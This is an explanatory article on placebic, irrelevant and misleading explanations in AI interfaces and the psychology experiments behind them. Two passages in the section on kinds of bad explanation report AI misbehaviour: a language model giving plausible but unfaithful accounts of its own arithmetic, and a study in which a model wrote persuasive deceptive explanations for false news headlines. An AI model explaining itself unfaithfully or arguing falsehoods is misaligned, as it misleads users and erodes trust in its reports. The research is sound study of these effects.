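# Irrelevant technical detail and uninformative explanations in AI interfaces

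## What an uninformative explanation is and how its effect is measured

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but tells the reader nothing new. The name comes from the placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. Psychologists first studied how people respond to such explanations from other people, and computer scientists later studied how people respond to them from AI systems.

In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022) built three versions of the screen on which Wiski, a school mathematics website, recommends the next exercise. The first named the exercise and gave no reason. The second added that the exercise "is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". This is phrased as a reason, but a student who already knows that a program chose the exercise learns nothing from it. In the third, students read that the exercise matched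 their current level and would take them an estimated one or two attempts, and they saw a chart of how many attempts their peers had needed. The program did use these factors. It rated students and exercises on a common scale, picked seven exercises slightly above the student's rating, and recommended the three that the student would probably solve in the fewest attempts, based on similar students' records.

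This work belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the methods and interfaces for showing people why an AI system gave an output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes the main current approaches. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. SHAP, a common attribution method, expresses a prediction as the sum of a base value and one contribution per input. Mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineers the computations inside a model, and few people outside the field can understand its results. Language models can also write self-explanations, which justify their own answers in ordinary prose.

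Much of explainable AI (XAI) aims to build trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, distinguishes two uses of an explanation, which are to help people recognise correct predictions and to expose wrong ones. Researchers who only want people to trust the system more tend to neglect the second. An uninformative explanation does neither, so any trust it produces has no basis in the system's quality.

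### Five things that pass for bad explanations

Writers on XAI apply words like "placebic", "meaningless" and "misleading" to several kinds of text that affect readers differently.

Placebic explanations, the emptiest kind, tell readers only what they already know. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) wrote pairs of explanations for a chess tutor. "This move is the most advantageous" is placebic because the learner already knows that the tutor recommends the best move. "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" names a tactic that the learner can look for in the next game. They call the second an actionable explanation, meaning one that gives new information the reader can use in later decisions. Whether an explanation is placebic depends on what the reader knows. Someone who thought the tutor picked moves at random would learn something from the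 first explanation.

Irrelevant technical detail can be true and new to the reader, but it doesn't help answer the question. For example, Ooge and his colleagues wrote Wiski's recommender in Python. If the screen displayed this fact beside exercise 4, students still wouldn't know why the exercise suited them. Psychologists have studied such additions mostly with neuroscience. They use the term "seductive allure effect" for the rise in an explanation's ratings when someone adds logically irrelevant neuroscience to it. The effect of irrelevant detail probably depends on the reader's expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a lay reader, while a doctor notices its flawed reasoning.

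Other explanations look wrong to the reader. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "cat" but highlight the trees behind the animal instead of its face. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people pictures of cats and dogs highlighted in this way and found that they underestimated the system's accuracy, which the experimenters had held constant. In a later experiment on a system that recognises activities in videos, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) found that users given inaccurate explanations agreed with the system less and performed worse than users given none. Ooge and colleagues cite the 2019 experiment as a conflicting result about placebo explanations. Most of the conflict disappears when explanations that look wrong are separated from placebo explanations, which are empty. A highlighted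 patch of background gives the viewer a reason to think that the system relies on the wrong part of the picture. The highlighting may even be accurate, because classifiers sometimes learn from coincidences in their training pictures.

An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. It is plausible if it sounds convincing to a reader, and faithful if it reflects how the system reached its output. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Anthropic's language model Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model's internal computation used two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues proposed the term "bogus explanations" for texts with low faithfulness and high plausibility.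 Not every self-explanation belongs in this class. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which some models predicted another model's behavior. Reading that model's explanations made the predictions more accurate, and for the best models it corrected roughly a third of the wrong ones.

Deceptive explanations argue for a false conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, had a language model complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." for false news headlines. For a false headline that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", the model supplied details of a nationwide bus tour. Among 1,192 participants, deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Because the deceptive ones made specific claims that sounded relevant, this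 result is weak evidence that uninformative explanations persuade people.

Labels in the literature do not always match these distinctions. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested explanations of electricity forecasts, using language models in place of human readers. Their "placebo" was a real explanation of the forecast for a different week. Its specific claims do not fit the case, and a careful reader could notice the mismatch. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, exclude random, misleading and false explanations from the placebic category and consider them generally unsuitable as a baseline.

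### What the experiments record

Experimenters also differ in what they count as an effect. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave people a diet app and a questionnaire about it. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues asked people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start drawing Social Security, the US public pension, and compared their choices with those of a calculator. Studies in this field use seven main outcomes.

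| Outcome | What the experimenter records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Whether a person does what someone asks | Letting a stranger go first at a copying machine |
| Explanation satisfaction | How good or sufficient people say an explanation is | Agreement with "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations", used by Shymanski and colleagues |
| Self-reported trust | How much people say they trust the system | Agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", used by Eiband and colleagues |
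| Felt understanding | How well people think they understand the system | Agreement that one has understood how the algorithm processed the data |
| Reliance | How often people follow the system's output | Taking an exercise that Wiski recommends instead of picking one from the list |
| Overreliance | How often people follow the output when it is wrong | Accepting a false verdict from an AI fact-checker |
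| Task performance | How well people do the task, with or without the system | Years between the chosen pension age and the best one |

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, divides measures of trust into self-reported and observed. Observed trust usually means the rate at which people agree with the model. This rate does not distinguish well-placed from misplaced trust, since a person who accepts every output scores highest. To detect overreliance, experimenters have to include wrong outputs and measure agreement with them separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment designed this way, in which the AI's verdict was correct on some claims and incorrect on others. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They also rated their confidence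 and the usefulness of the explanation from 1 to 7.

What users report and what they do often disagree. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed explanations of the advice they got, but they accepted no more of it and felt no surer of their decisions. Eye tracking showed their attention moving to the explanation and away from the shift plan they were supposed to be checking. Ooge and colleagues found the reverse pattern among Wiski's students, who accepted more recommendations when they read the placebic sentence than when they read nothing, but did not report significantly more trust. Whether people trust empty explanations could therefore depend on which measure is used.

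### Comparing three groups

Most experiments on explanations have compared people who get one with people who do not. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020) found this to be the usual contrast in the 21 comparative user studies they reviewed in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*. Only two of the studies varied fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation follows the model. Shymanski and colleagues object in their chess paper that almost any explanation will do better than none on most measures, so doing better than none is weak evidence of quality. Eiband and colleagues had already proposed a placebic baseline for this reason.

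The remedy is to assign people at random to three groups that use the same system and differ only in the text they see. Call the mean ratings N for no explanation, P for a placebic explanation and R for a real one. The presence effect is P − N, the difference between giving a placebic explanation and giving none. The content effect is R − P, the difference between giving a real explanation and giving a placebic one. Together they make up the whole gain:

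R − N = (P − N) + (R − P)

Suppose researchers ask people to rate their trust in a film recommender from 1 to 7, and the mean is 4.0 without explanations and 5.0 with real ones. If a placebic group averages 4.7, the presence effect is 0.7 and the content effect is 0.3, so most of the gain comes from the appearance of a reason. If the placebic group averages 4.1 instead, nearly all of the gain comes from the content. Without a placebic group, the researchers would see the same one-point gain in both cases and might attribute all of it to people knowing why the system picked a film.

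The design also separates two easily confused claims: that empty explanations raise trust, which concerns the presence effect, and that they do as well as real ones, which concerns the content effect. The second claim could be true even if neither kind of explanation helps.

R − P isolates the effect of content only if the two texts are otherwise alike. On Wiski's screens, the placebic version was a single sentence, while the real one had several sentences and a chart, so some of the difference between those groups might come from length or from the chart. The pension texts were more closely matched, and for a couple with short lifespans the placebic text was longer than the actionable one. The presence effect cannot be measured by asking how satisfied people were with the explanation, because those who saw none cannot sensibly answer. Shymanski and colleagues put their questions about the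 AI agent only to the two groups that had received explanations, and asked all three groups about the practice session. Their data on satisfaction with the agent can therefore be used to measure a content effect but not a presence effect.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

If people trust placebic and real explanations equally, the content effect is close to zero. Researchers sometimes support this claim by reporting no significant difference between the groups, but that is not enough. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. If chance would produce such a gap quite often, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large one.

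Small groups make it likely that a study will miss a real difference. Wiski's placebic and real groups had 12 students each. If ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups of this size extends about 1.3 points either side of the observed value. Such a study would miss a true difference of one point about two times in three.

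An equivalence test requires evidence for a claim of equality. Before looking at the data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the real explanation's effect exceeds the placebic explanation's by at least the margin, and the second tests the reverse. If the researchers can reject both hypotheses, they may call the groups equivalent. At the usual 5% threshold, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

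In the pension experiment, equivalence testing gave different results on two measures. There were 63 people per group, and Shymanski and colleagues set the margin at 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. On satisfaction with the agent, their test statistics imply a gap of about 0.05 points with a standard error of about 0.27. The gap is roughly 1.7 standard errors inside the margin (p = .048), so the two kinds of explanation narrowly passed as equally satisfying. With a margin of 0.4 they would have failed. On explanatory power, which is how much people felt the explanations had helped them, the actionable texts led by about 0.44 points. The ordinary test found no significant difference (p = .091), but the equivalence test did not establish equivalence either (p = .416). The data therefore leave open whether the texts differed on this measure, though a reader who saw only the ordinary test might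 have concluded that people could not tell them apart.

Lukassen and colleagues use a related Bayesian test. They choose a range of odds ratios to treat as no effect, here 0.84 to 1.20, and then calculate the probability, given the data, that the odds ratio falls within it. They require a probability of 95% to claim practical equivalence. In their first experiment, language models judged the size of a forecast's error, and the analysis compared models given the explanation and its supporting data with models given neither. The probability that the odds ratio fell within the range was only about 35%. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.69 to 2.18, which includes both a moderate reduction and a doubling of the odds of a correct answer.

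## Field experiments on empty reasons for a request

Research on placebic explanations began with requests between strangers. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested whether people listen to the content of a request or mainly recognise its form. An experimenter sat in view of the copying machine in a library at the City University of New York. When someone had put papers on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter walked over and asked to go first.

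The researchers randomly assigned each of the 120 people they approached to hear one of three wordings. The plain request was "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" The placebic version added "because I have to make copies", which was already obvious from the request. The third added a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. A request counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer.

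People who attend to the content should treat the placebic version like the plain request, since both contain the same information. People who habitually say yes to any request that comes with a reason should treat it like the version with a real reason. Langer and colleagues expected people to follow habit for small requests and consider the content of large ones, where agreeing is a greater burden. The rates fitted this prediction. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals by Wilson's method, which suits small groups.

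| Request | Wording | Gave way | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No reason | 9 of 15 | 60% | 36–80% |
| Small | Placebic reason | 14 of 15 | 93% | 70–99% |
| Small | Real reason | 15 of 16 | 94% | 72–99% |
| Large | No reason | 6 of 25 | 24% | 11–43% |
| Large | Placebic reason | 6 of 25 | 24% | 11–43% |
| Large | Real reason | 10 of 24 | 42% | 24–61% |

For the small request, the presence effect was 33 percentage points and the content effect was less than one point. For the large request, the presence effect was zero and the content effect was 18 points.

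### The mindlessness account

Langer and colleagues explain the result with scripts, which are sequences of events so familiar from experience that people no longer examine each step. A small request with a reason follows a familiar script, so the other person complies without checking what the reason was. The researchers call this mindless behavior. On their account, people start attending to content when the structure of a message is unfamiliar or when the response takes effort. In *Matters of mind* (1992), Langer defines mindlessness more broadly as over-reliance on categories and distinctions drawn in the past.

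Two further experiments tested the account using written messages. In the first, the researchers mailed a pointless five-item questionnaire, asking, for example, whether the subway or the bus is more enjoyable, to 40 Manhattan physicians and 40 people picked from the telephone directory. The cover letter either requested or demanded its return, with or without a signature. The researchers assumed that signed requests and unsigned demands were familiar kinds of letter. Physicians returned 55% of the questionnaires that came with a familiar kind of letter and 32% of the others, while people from the directory returned 20% and 37%. The researchers had predicted that familiarity would matter only to the physicians, and a planned test comparing physicians who got a familiar kind of letter with everyone else was significant. Afterwards they suggested that office workers were probably used to different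 kinds of letter.

Before the next experiment, the researchers checked what kind of memo secretaries usually received. They collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo that asked only for its own return to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request returned it, compared with 18 of the 30 who got another form. The paper reports this difference as significant at the 5% level, but that is true only for a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives p = .08.

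Neither written experiment included a placebic reason, so they provide evidence about scripts in general, not about empty explanations. They also rest on the assumption that anyone who thought about the message would have ignored it. A secretary could have thought about it and decided that returning a sheet of paper was less trouble than finding out who wanted it. Langer and colleagues concede that people in such studies may be thinking, but not about what the researchers consider relevant.

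### How uncertain the percentages are

The famous jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people, with 14 of 15 giving way instead of 9 of 15. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 58 percentage points. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the gap is just over the usual significance threshold of two standard errors. Fisher's exact test, which avoids an approximation that works poorly in groups this small, gives p = .08. The original paper's significant result comes from comparing the plain request with both kinds of reason together.

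The evidence that the placebic reason worked as well as the real one is weaker still. The observed difference is under half a percentage point, but the interval runs from 22 points in favor of the placebic reason to 24 points in favor of the real one. Because 14 of 15 people said yes to the placebic reason, a better reason could hardly have raised that rate.

The theory depends most on the contrast between small and large requests. Gelman puts the difference between the two presence effects at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 19, so the data are compatible with no difference. The contrast is also weakened because the size of a request depended partly on the person approached. Someone with 30 pages to copy could only get a small request, and someone with three pages could only get a large one. People with long copying jobs may differ from people with short ones in other ways,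 such as how much of a hurry they are in.

Gelman also combines the small and large requests, which gives compliance of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with the placebic reason and 62.5% with the real one. The presence effect (standard error about 11 points) and the content effect are both 12.5 points, so half of the gain from a real reason came from its content. The paper reports the overall effect of wording as significant at the 5% level, but its statistic, F(2, 108) = 3.02, corresponds to p = .053.

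### Folkes and the controllability objection

The main challenge came from Valerie Folkes, who thought that people at the copying machine do listen to the reason and consider whether the person asking could control it. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three studies at copying machines and a fourth with undergraduates. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick".

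Both sentences have the form of a reason, so a listener who responded only to form would treat them alike. In the next two studies, with 42 and 96 people, controllable reasons also produced less compliance than the wordings from 1978, and neither study reproduced the original pattern. In the fourth study, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think about the requests, and concluded from their pattern of compliance that they had processed the content in depth. This result is weak evidence about people given no such instructions.

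"Because I don't want to wait" tells the listener something new and unflattering about the person asking, so it is not a placebic reason. Folkes's first study is therefore good evidence against the claim that any reason will do, but it does not show whether an empty reason helps. The evidence on that question comes from the second and third studies, which failed to replicate the original result, and the second had fewer participants than the small-request half of the original study.

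Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, pooled Folkes's reason conditions and found an effect of −0.03 standard deviations (d). This average is hard to interpret because it mixes reasons that put people off with reasons that may have helped.

Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal. According to Gelman, who quotes the reply, they saw nothing in Folkes's results to change their position: "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." On its own, that sentence fits almost any result. The 1978 paper made the more specific claim that people pay attention when a message has an unfamiliar structure or asks for effort. "Because I don't want to wait" has the same structure as "because I'm in a rush", so the 1978 account predicts that people will comply with both when the request is small. Folkes's first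 study counts against that prediction, unless the requests were large enough to make people pay attention.

### Later replications

Heino and colleagues found only one published direct replication, by Key, Edlund, Sagarin and Bizer in 2009. Compared with giving no reason, a placebic reason raised compliance by d = 0.67 and a real one by d = 0.69. This is the best support for the original small-request result, with 129 participants compared with the 46 who received small requests in 1978. If the three groups were of equal size, the effect of giving a reason has a 95% interval of roughly 0.25 to 1.1. The difference between real and placebic reasons is close to zero, with an uncertainty of about 0.4 in either direction. The researchers excluded 34 of their original 163 participants, and excluding that many can change a result if the exclusions are uneven across the groups.

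*Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009) reports that Key and colleagues also looked for personality differences. They expected students who enjoy hard thinking to resist more, but these students gave way about as often as the others. This is a little surprising if the placebic reason works because people do not think, although even someone who enjoys thinking may not bother to do so over a few photocopies. Students who closely monitor their own social behavior gave way less often, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

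Looser replications found smaller effects. Heino and colleagues calculate that reasons of either kind raised compliance with small requests by d = 0.43 in a 1998 experiment by Pollock and colleagues, or by 0.22 without an extra persuasion condition. For a 1995 experiment by Slugoski, they calculate effects of 0.15 for small requests and 0.21 for large ones. The effect should have been larger for small requests, according to the mindlessness account.

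Heino and colleagues then tested reasons in text messages to Finnish vocational students, whom they had asked to wear a motion sensor for a week. Each morning they sent some students a plain reminder and others one that opened with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Each group had about 130 students, and average wearing time was 4,480 minutes with the plain reminder and 4,550 with the reason. An equivalence test ruled out effects larger than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction.

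This is firm evidence against the general claim that giving a reason makes people more likely to comply, but it has little bearing on the copying machine experiment. The students had already agreed to wear the sensor, so the messages did not call for a new decision, and wearing it for a week is not a small request. Heino and colleagues accept that they did not test the narrower claim that reasons help when the request is small, but they remain pessimistic about the general one.

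### Whether "because" works by itself

Popular accounts claim much more than these data show. When the request was small, 9 of 15 people granted the plain version, and when it was large, 19 of 25 refused the placebic one. Yet the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in 2003, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Generalization and truth*, that people rejected the plain request and accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation. Gelman criticises a 2024 CNBC article about Jonah Berger's book *Magic Words*, which said that "because" made people more than 50% more likely to comply. That figure fits the small request, but over all requests the placebic reason raised compliance by a third.

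The experiment could not have shown that the word "because" has an effect of its own, since no group heard a reason without it. To test this, researchers would need a version such as "I have to make copies. May I use the xerox machine?" If people agreed to this as often as to the version with "because", the word would have made no difference.

The placebic reason may also carry some information. "I have to make copies" suggests an obligation, which a listener might take as a sign of urgency. It can also work as politeness. By offering even a poor reason, the speaker acknowledges that they are asking for something, instead of seeming to feel entitled to it. A listener could notice that the reason is empty and still respond to the courtesy.

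These readings would also explain why the placebic reason failed for the large request. A hint of need or a polite phrase may be enough to get people to accept a minute's wait but not a long one. People could consciously weigh the reason against the wait, so the difference between small and large requests does not show that they switched from acting out of habit to thinking.

### What giving way shows about belief

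The experimenters at the copying machine recorded whether people let a stranger go first, but not whether they believed the stranger's reason, found it satisfactory or could repeat it afterwards. Shymanski and colleagues read the experiment as showing that people may be satisfied by a placebic explanation, but someone can find a reason silly and still let the stranger go first. Someone can also accept that the stranger is in a rush and refuse because of their own deadline.

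The reason also serves a different purpose in the two settings. At the copying machine, it justifies a request, and the listener has to decide whether to help. An AI system's explanation is supposed to account for an output, and the reader has to decide whether the output is right. Politeness can be enough to make someone help, but it isn't evidence that an output is correct. Eiband and colleagues were therefore testing a new claim about trust when they used the three-group design in a diet app, and the copying-machine results could suggest that claim but not support it.

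## Rating experiments on irrelevant neuroscience

Thirty years after the copying machine experiment, in which nobody had to judge the stranger's reason, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to judge explanations of psychological findings. They tested whether people find an explanation more satisfying when it mentions the brain, even if the brain is irrelevant to the point. The seductive allure effect takes its name from their paper, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*.

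### Good explanations and circular ones

The researchers took 18 psychological findings, such as babies' ability to do simple arithmetic, and prepared four explanations of each. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones were circular and only restated the finding. Both kinds came with and without irrelevant neuroscience. Participants rated how satisfying they found an explanation, from −3 to +3.

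One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge". Experimenters showed people facts that about half the population knew, and asked what share of other people would know them. People who knew a fact guessed too high. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say 80%. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints the four explanations with slight edits. The good explanation is that people "have trouble switching their point of view" and project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one is that people "make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", which only restates the finding. The neuroscience versions add that brain scans link the curse to "the frontal lobe brain circuitry, known to be involved in self-knowledge", but this doesn't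 explain why people guess too high.

Someone who has just read about the curse of knowledge learns nothing from the circular explanation, so it is placebic. The gap between the ratings of good and circular explanations is therefore a content effect. The experiment could not measure a presence effect, because nobody rated a finding presented without an explanation.

The first participants were 81 novices. Each read both good and circular explanations, but some saw only versions with neuroscience and the others only versions without. Circular explanations had an average rating of −0.73 without neuroscience and 0.16 with it. Good explanations rose only from 0.86 to 0.90. Neuroscience cut the gap between good and circular explanations from 1.59 points to 0.74, but circular explanations with neuroscience still scored 0.70 points below good ones without it.

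The researchers then tested 22 students who were taking a course in cognitive neuroscience. Adding neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to these students too, even after the course. The course may still have helped, because an experiment with 22 people could easily miss a moderate reduction in the effect.

Adding neuroscience did not raise 48 experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their average rating of good explanations from 0.41 to −0.22. This also helps answer a possible objection that the added neuroscience was not entirely irrelevant, since a mention of self-knowledge hints that people's own knowledge gets in their way. If such hints had explained anything, experts should have been the most likely to value them.

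All three groups rated good explanations above circular ones. The 2008 results therefore support the claim that irrelevant neuroscience makes a circular explanation more satisfying to non-experts, but not the stronger claim that it makes a circular explanation as satisfying as a good one.

### Repeating the text experiment

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment five times online with a total of 797 people, using only circular explanations. In every repetition, people who read explanations containing neuroscience gave higher ratings, by 0.16 to 0.45 points on a 7-point scale, and the difference was significant in four of the five. The average rise, weighted by sample size, was 0.34 points. Pooling the repetitions with the original experiment gave a rise of 0.40 points, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.57. The effect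 is repeatable, but the original estimate of 0.89 points was probably too high.

The participants in these replications were also less critical than the 2008 novices. They rated circular explanations without neuroscience 4.1 to 4.2 on average, just above the middle of the scale, whereas the novices had found them clearly unsatisfying.

In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) used four of the 18 findings and controlled for length, because the original explanations with neuroscience were always longer. Their 322 participants rated explanations with neuroscience 0.34 on average and those without it 0.11. Good explanations averaged 0.58 and circular ones −0.13. Quality therefore made about three times as much difference to ratings as neuroscience did.

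In another of their experiments, 255 people saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one. They generally picked the good one, except when only the circular one contained neuroscience. A fairly small advantage in ratings can therefore matter when people have to choose. The researchers concede that people rarely get to compare several explanations of the same thing.

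A larger experiment took place in a mandatory lecture on good scientific practice for biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen. Since 2008, the lecturer has given each student a slip of paper with one of the four explanations of the curse of knowledge and asked them to rate it from −2 to +2. Väth and colleagues report the ratings of 887 students up to 2022, excluding two years when teaching was online. The table shows these ratings alongside those of the 2008 novices, who used a wider scale and judged all 18 findings.

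| Explanation | 81 novices in 2008 (−3 to +3) | 887 Göttingen students (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Good, without neuroscience | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Good, with neuroscience | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Circular, without neuroscience | −0.73 | −0.04 |
| Circular, with neuroscience | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The Göttingen students responded more like the 2008 experts than like the 2008 novices. Neuroscience lowered their rating of the good explanation by 0.55 points and raised their rating of the circular one by only 0.11, which narrowed the gap between the two. The gap also narrowed among the novices, but because neuroscience raised their ratings of the circular explanations.

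This result depends on a single finding, which the researchers did not test statistically. Average ratings also varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part. A lecturer who ran the demonstration once, with 50 or 60 students, could have reached almost any conclusion.

Väth and colleagues therefore ran an online study with all 18 findings, after registering their hypotheses. They collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people, most of whom rated one explanation of each of the four kinds. For one of the findings, the curse of knowledge, people with roughly the same education as the students again rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest. The classroom result may therefore be specific to that finding. Across all 18, people with less expertise gave higher ratings when an explanation contained neuroscience, as in 2008.

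In the original 2008 results, neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations much more than those of good ones, but Väth and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind online. Perhaps neuroscience makes any explanation a little more attractive to lay readers, whether or not the explanation is sound. The study is weak evidence for this, because detecting a difference between two effects takes more data than detecting either effect. The researchers had hoped for 1,000 participants but stopped at 584 for lack of time, and 154 of those had rated nothing.

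A change in the wording may also have mattered. Väth and colleagues put the neuroscience in its own sentence so that the rest of the explanation stayed the same. In 2015, Weisberg and colleagues had noticed a weaker effect for a finding whose explanations already had this layout. They suggested that readers could more easily see that the neuroscience was irrelevant when it was in a separate sentence.

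Väth and colleagues were most struck by how little the quality of an explanation mattered. Online, good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and even some researchers with years of experience gave a circular explanation 2 or 3 points out of 3. Ratings varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and circular explanations. The results of an experiment that uses only one or two findings may therefore depend more on those findings than on the effect of adding neuroscience.

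A closely related result, the reductive allure effect, has been harder to replicate. This effect is a rise in ratings when an explanation contains irrelevant detail from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, did not find it in three preregistered online experiments, even with materials similar and sometimes identical to those used before. FORRT's replication database entry, *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, records another failure from a student project. The students also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (p = .062), so their experiment may have been too insensitive to detect much. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, did find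 that jargon more generally can raise satisfaction even as it makes an explanation harder to understand.

### Expertise and training

Väth and colleagues asked their online participants to place themselves at one of six levels, from no high school diploma to a research or teaching post in neuroscience or a related field. The higher the level, the less neuroscience helped an explanation. In their statistical model, neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 among people without a diploma. The advantage disappeared somewhere between a degree in natural sciences and a PhD in neuroscience, and at the top level neuroscience reduced the odds by about 40%. These figures depend on the assumption that each step up changes the effect by the same amount, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

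The trend is consistent with the 2008 experts' dislike of irrelevant neuroscience. But the six levels mix general education with knowledge of the brain, since only the top two require training in neuroscience or a related field. Either long schooling or knowledge of the subject might make people less susceptible to irrelevant neuroscience.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or in philosophy. The effect persisted among scientists who judged explanations from outside their own field. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, conclude that expertise protects people only within their field, and only if they have at least an undergraduate degree in a relevant subject. They also cite an experiment in which hiring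 specialists, who knew about personality tests but were not neuroscientists, resisted irrelevant neuroscience about a personality test. Knowing the subject being explained may therefore be enough to resist irrelevant neuroscience.

It is less clear whether experts are better at recognising circular explanations that contain no neuroscience. In the study by Hopkins and her colleagues, experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap of more than two points. Väth and colleagues expected a similar result, but the gap did not increase significantly with expertise. They suggest that experts may overestimate how well they understand their own field and so fail to notice that an explanation is missing.

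Researchers have found no personal characteristic other than expertise that reliably predicts who is susceptible. People who enjoy hard thinking are not reliably less susceptible, and neither are people who do well on tests of logic or reflective thinking. Key and colleagues also found no reliable effect of enjoying hard thinking in their copying-machine replication. These null results are hard to reconcile with the idea that irrelevant detail works only on people who don't bother to think.

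### Pictures of brains

Many commentators worried more about brain scans than about words, and called the scans "seductive" and "dazzling" years before anyone had tested whether they sway readers. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain-scan studies. In one, the writer concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. This is a mistake, because two activities can use the same part of the brain without one improving the other. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone, and rated on a 4-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each made sense. Articles with a brain image got the highest ratings, while those with a bar graph were rated no higher than those with text alone.

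McCabe and Castel then tested whether students had simply been responding to a complicated picture. They compared the brain image with a coloured map of brain activity that most people would not recognise as a brain. The 128 students preferred the reasoning when the article came with the brain image, but the evidence is weak, because the paper's test statistic, t(127) = 1.85, gives p = .07 on a two-sided test.

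In their last experiment, McCabe and Castel gave 108 students a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without a brain image, and asked whether they agreed that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector. Students who saw the image agreed more, by about 0.26 points on a 4-point scale. The image made no difference to whether students thought the headline was a good summary. They put the three effects at 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations and described them as small to medium.

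They also described the brain image and the bar graph as equivalent in information, which is not quite right. The bars gave the total activity in the temporal lobe while watching television and doing arithmetic, and the brain images showed where in the lobe the activity was. The writer argued that the two activities use the brain in the same way. Patches in the same place support that argument slightly better than bars of the same height, so a student who preferred the brain image may have been paying attention to the evidence.

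Michael and colleagues wanted to build on the BBC experiment but had trouble reproducing its basic result. They ended up repeating it ten times, with 1,971 people in total. Some were New Zealand students or schoolchildren, some were members of the public, and the rest were online workers. Half of the experiments used the unaltered article, and half used a version in which experts criticised its claims. The effect of the brain image ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points. Four of the ten differences were in the opposite direction to the original result, and only one of the ten was significant, in an experiment with 68 people.

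Pooling the ten new experiments with the original data gives an effect of 0.07 points on the 4-point scale (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14), about a quarter of the original estimate. The new experiments alone average less than 0.04 points when weighted by size. If average agreement with the article is 2.77 without the image, an effect of that size raises it to about 2.81.

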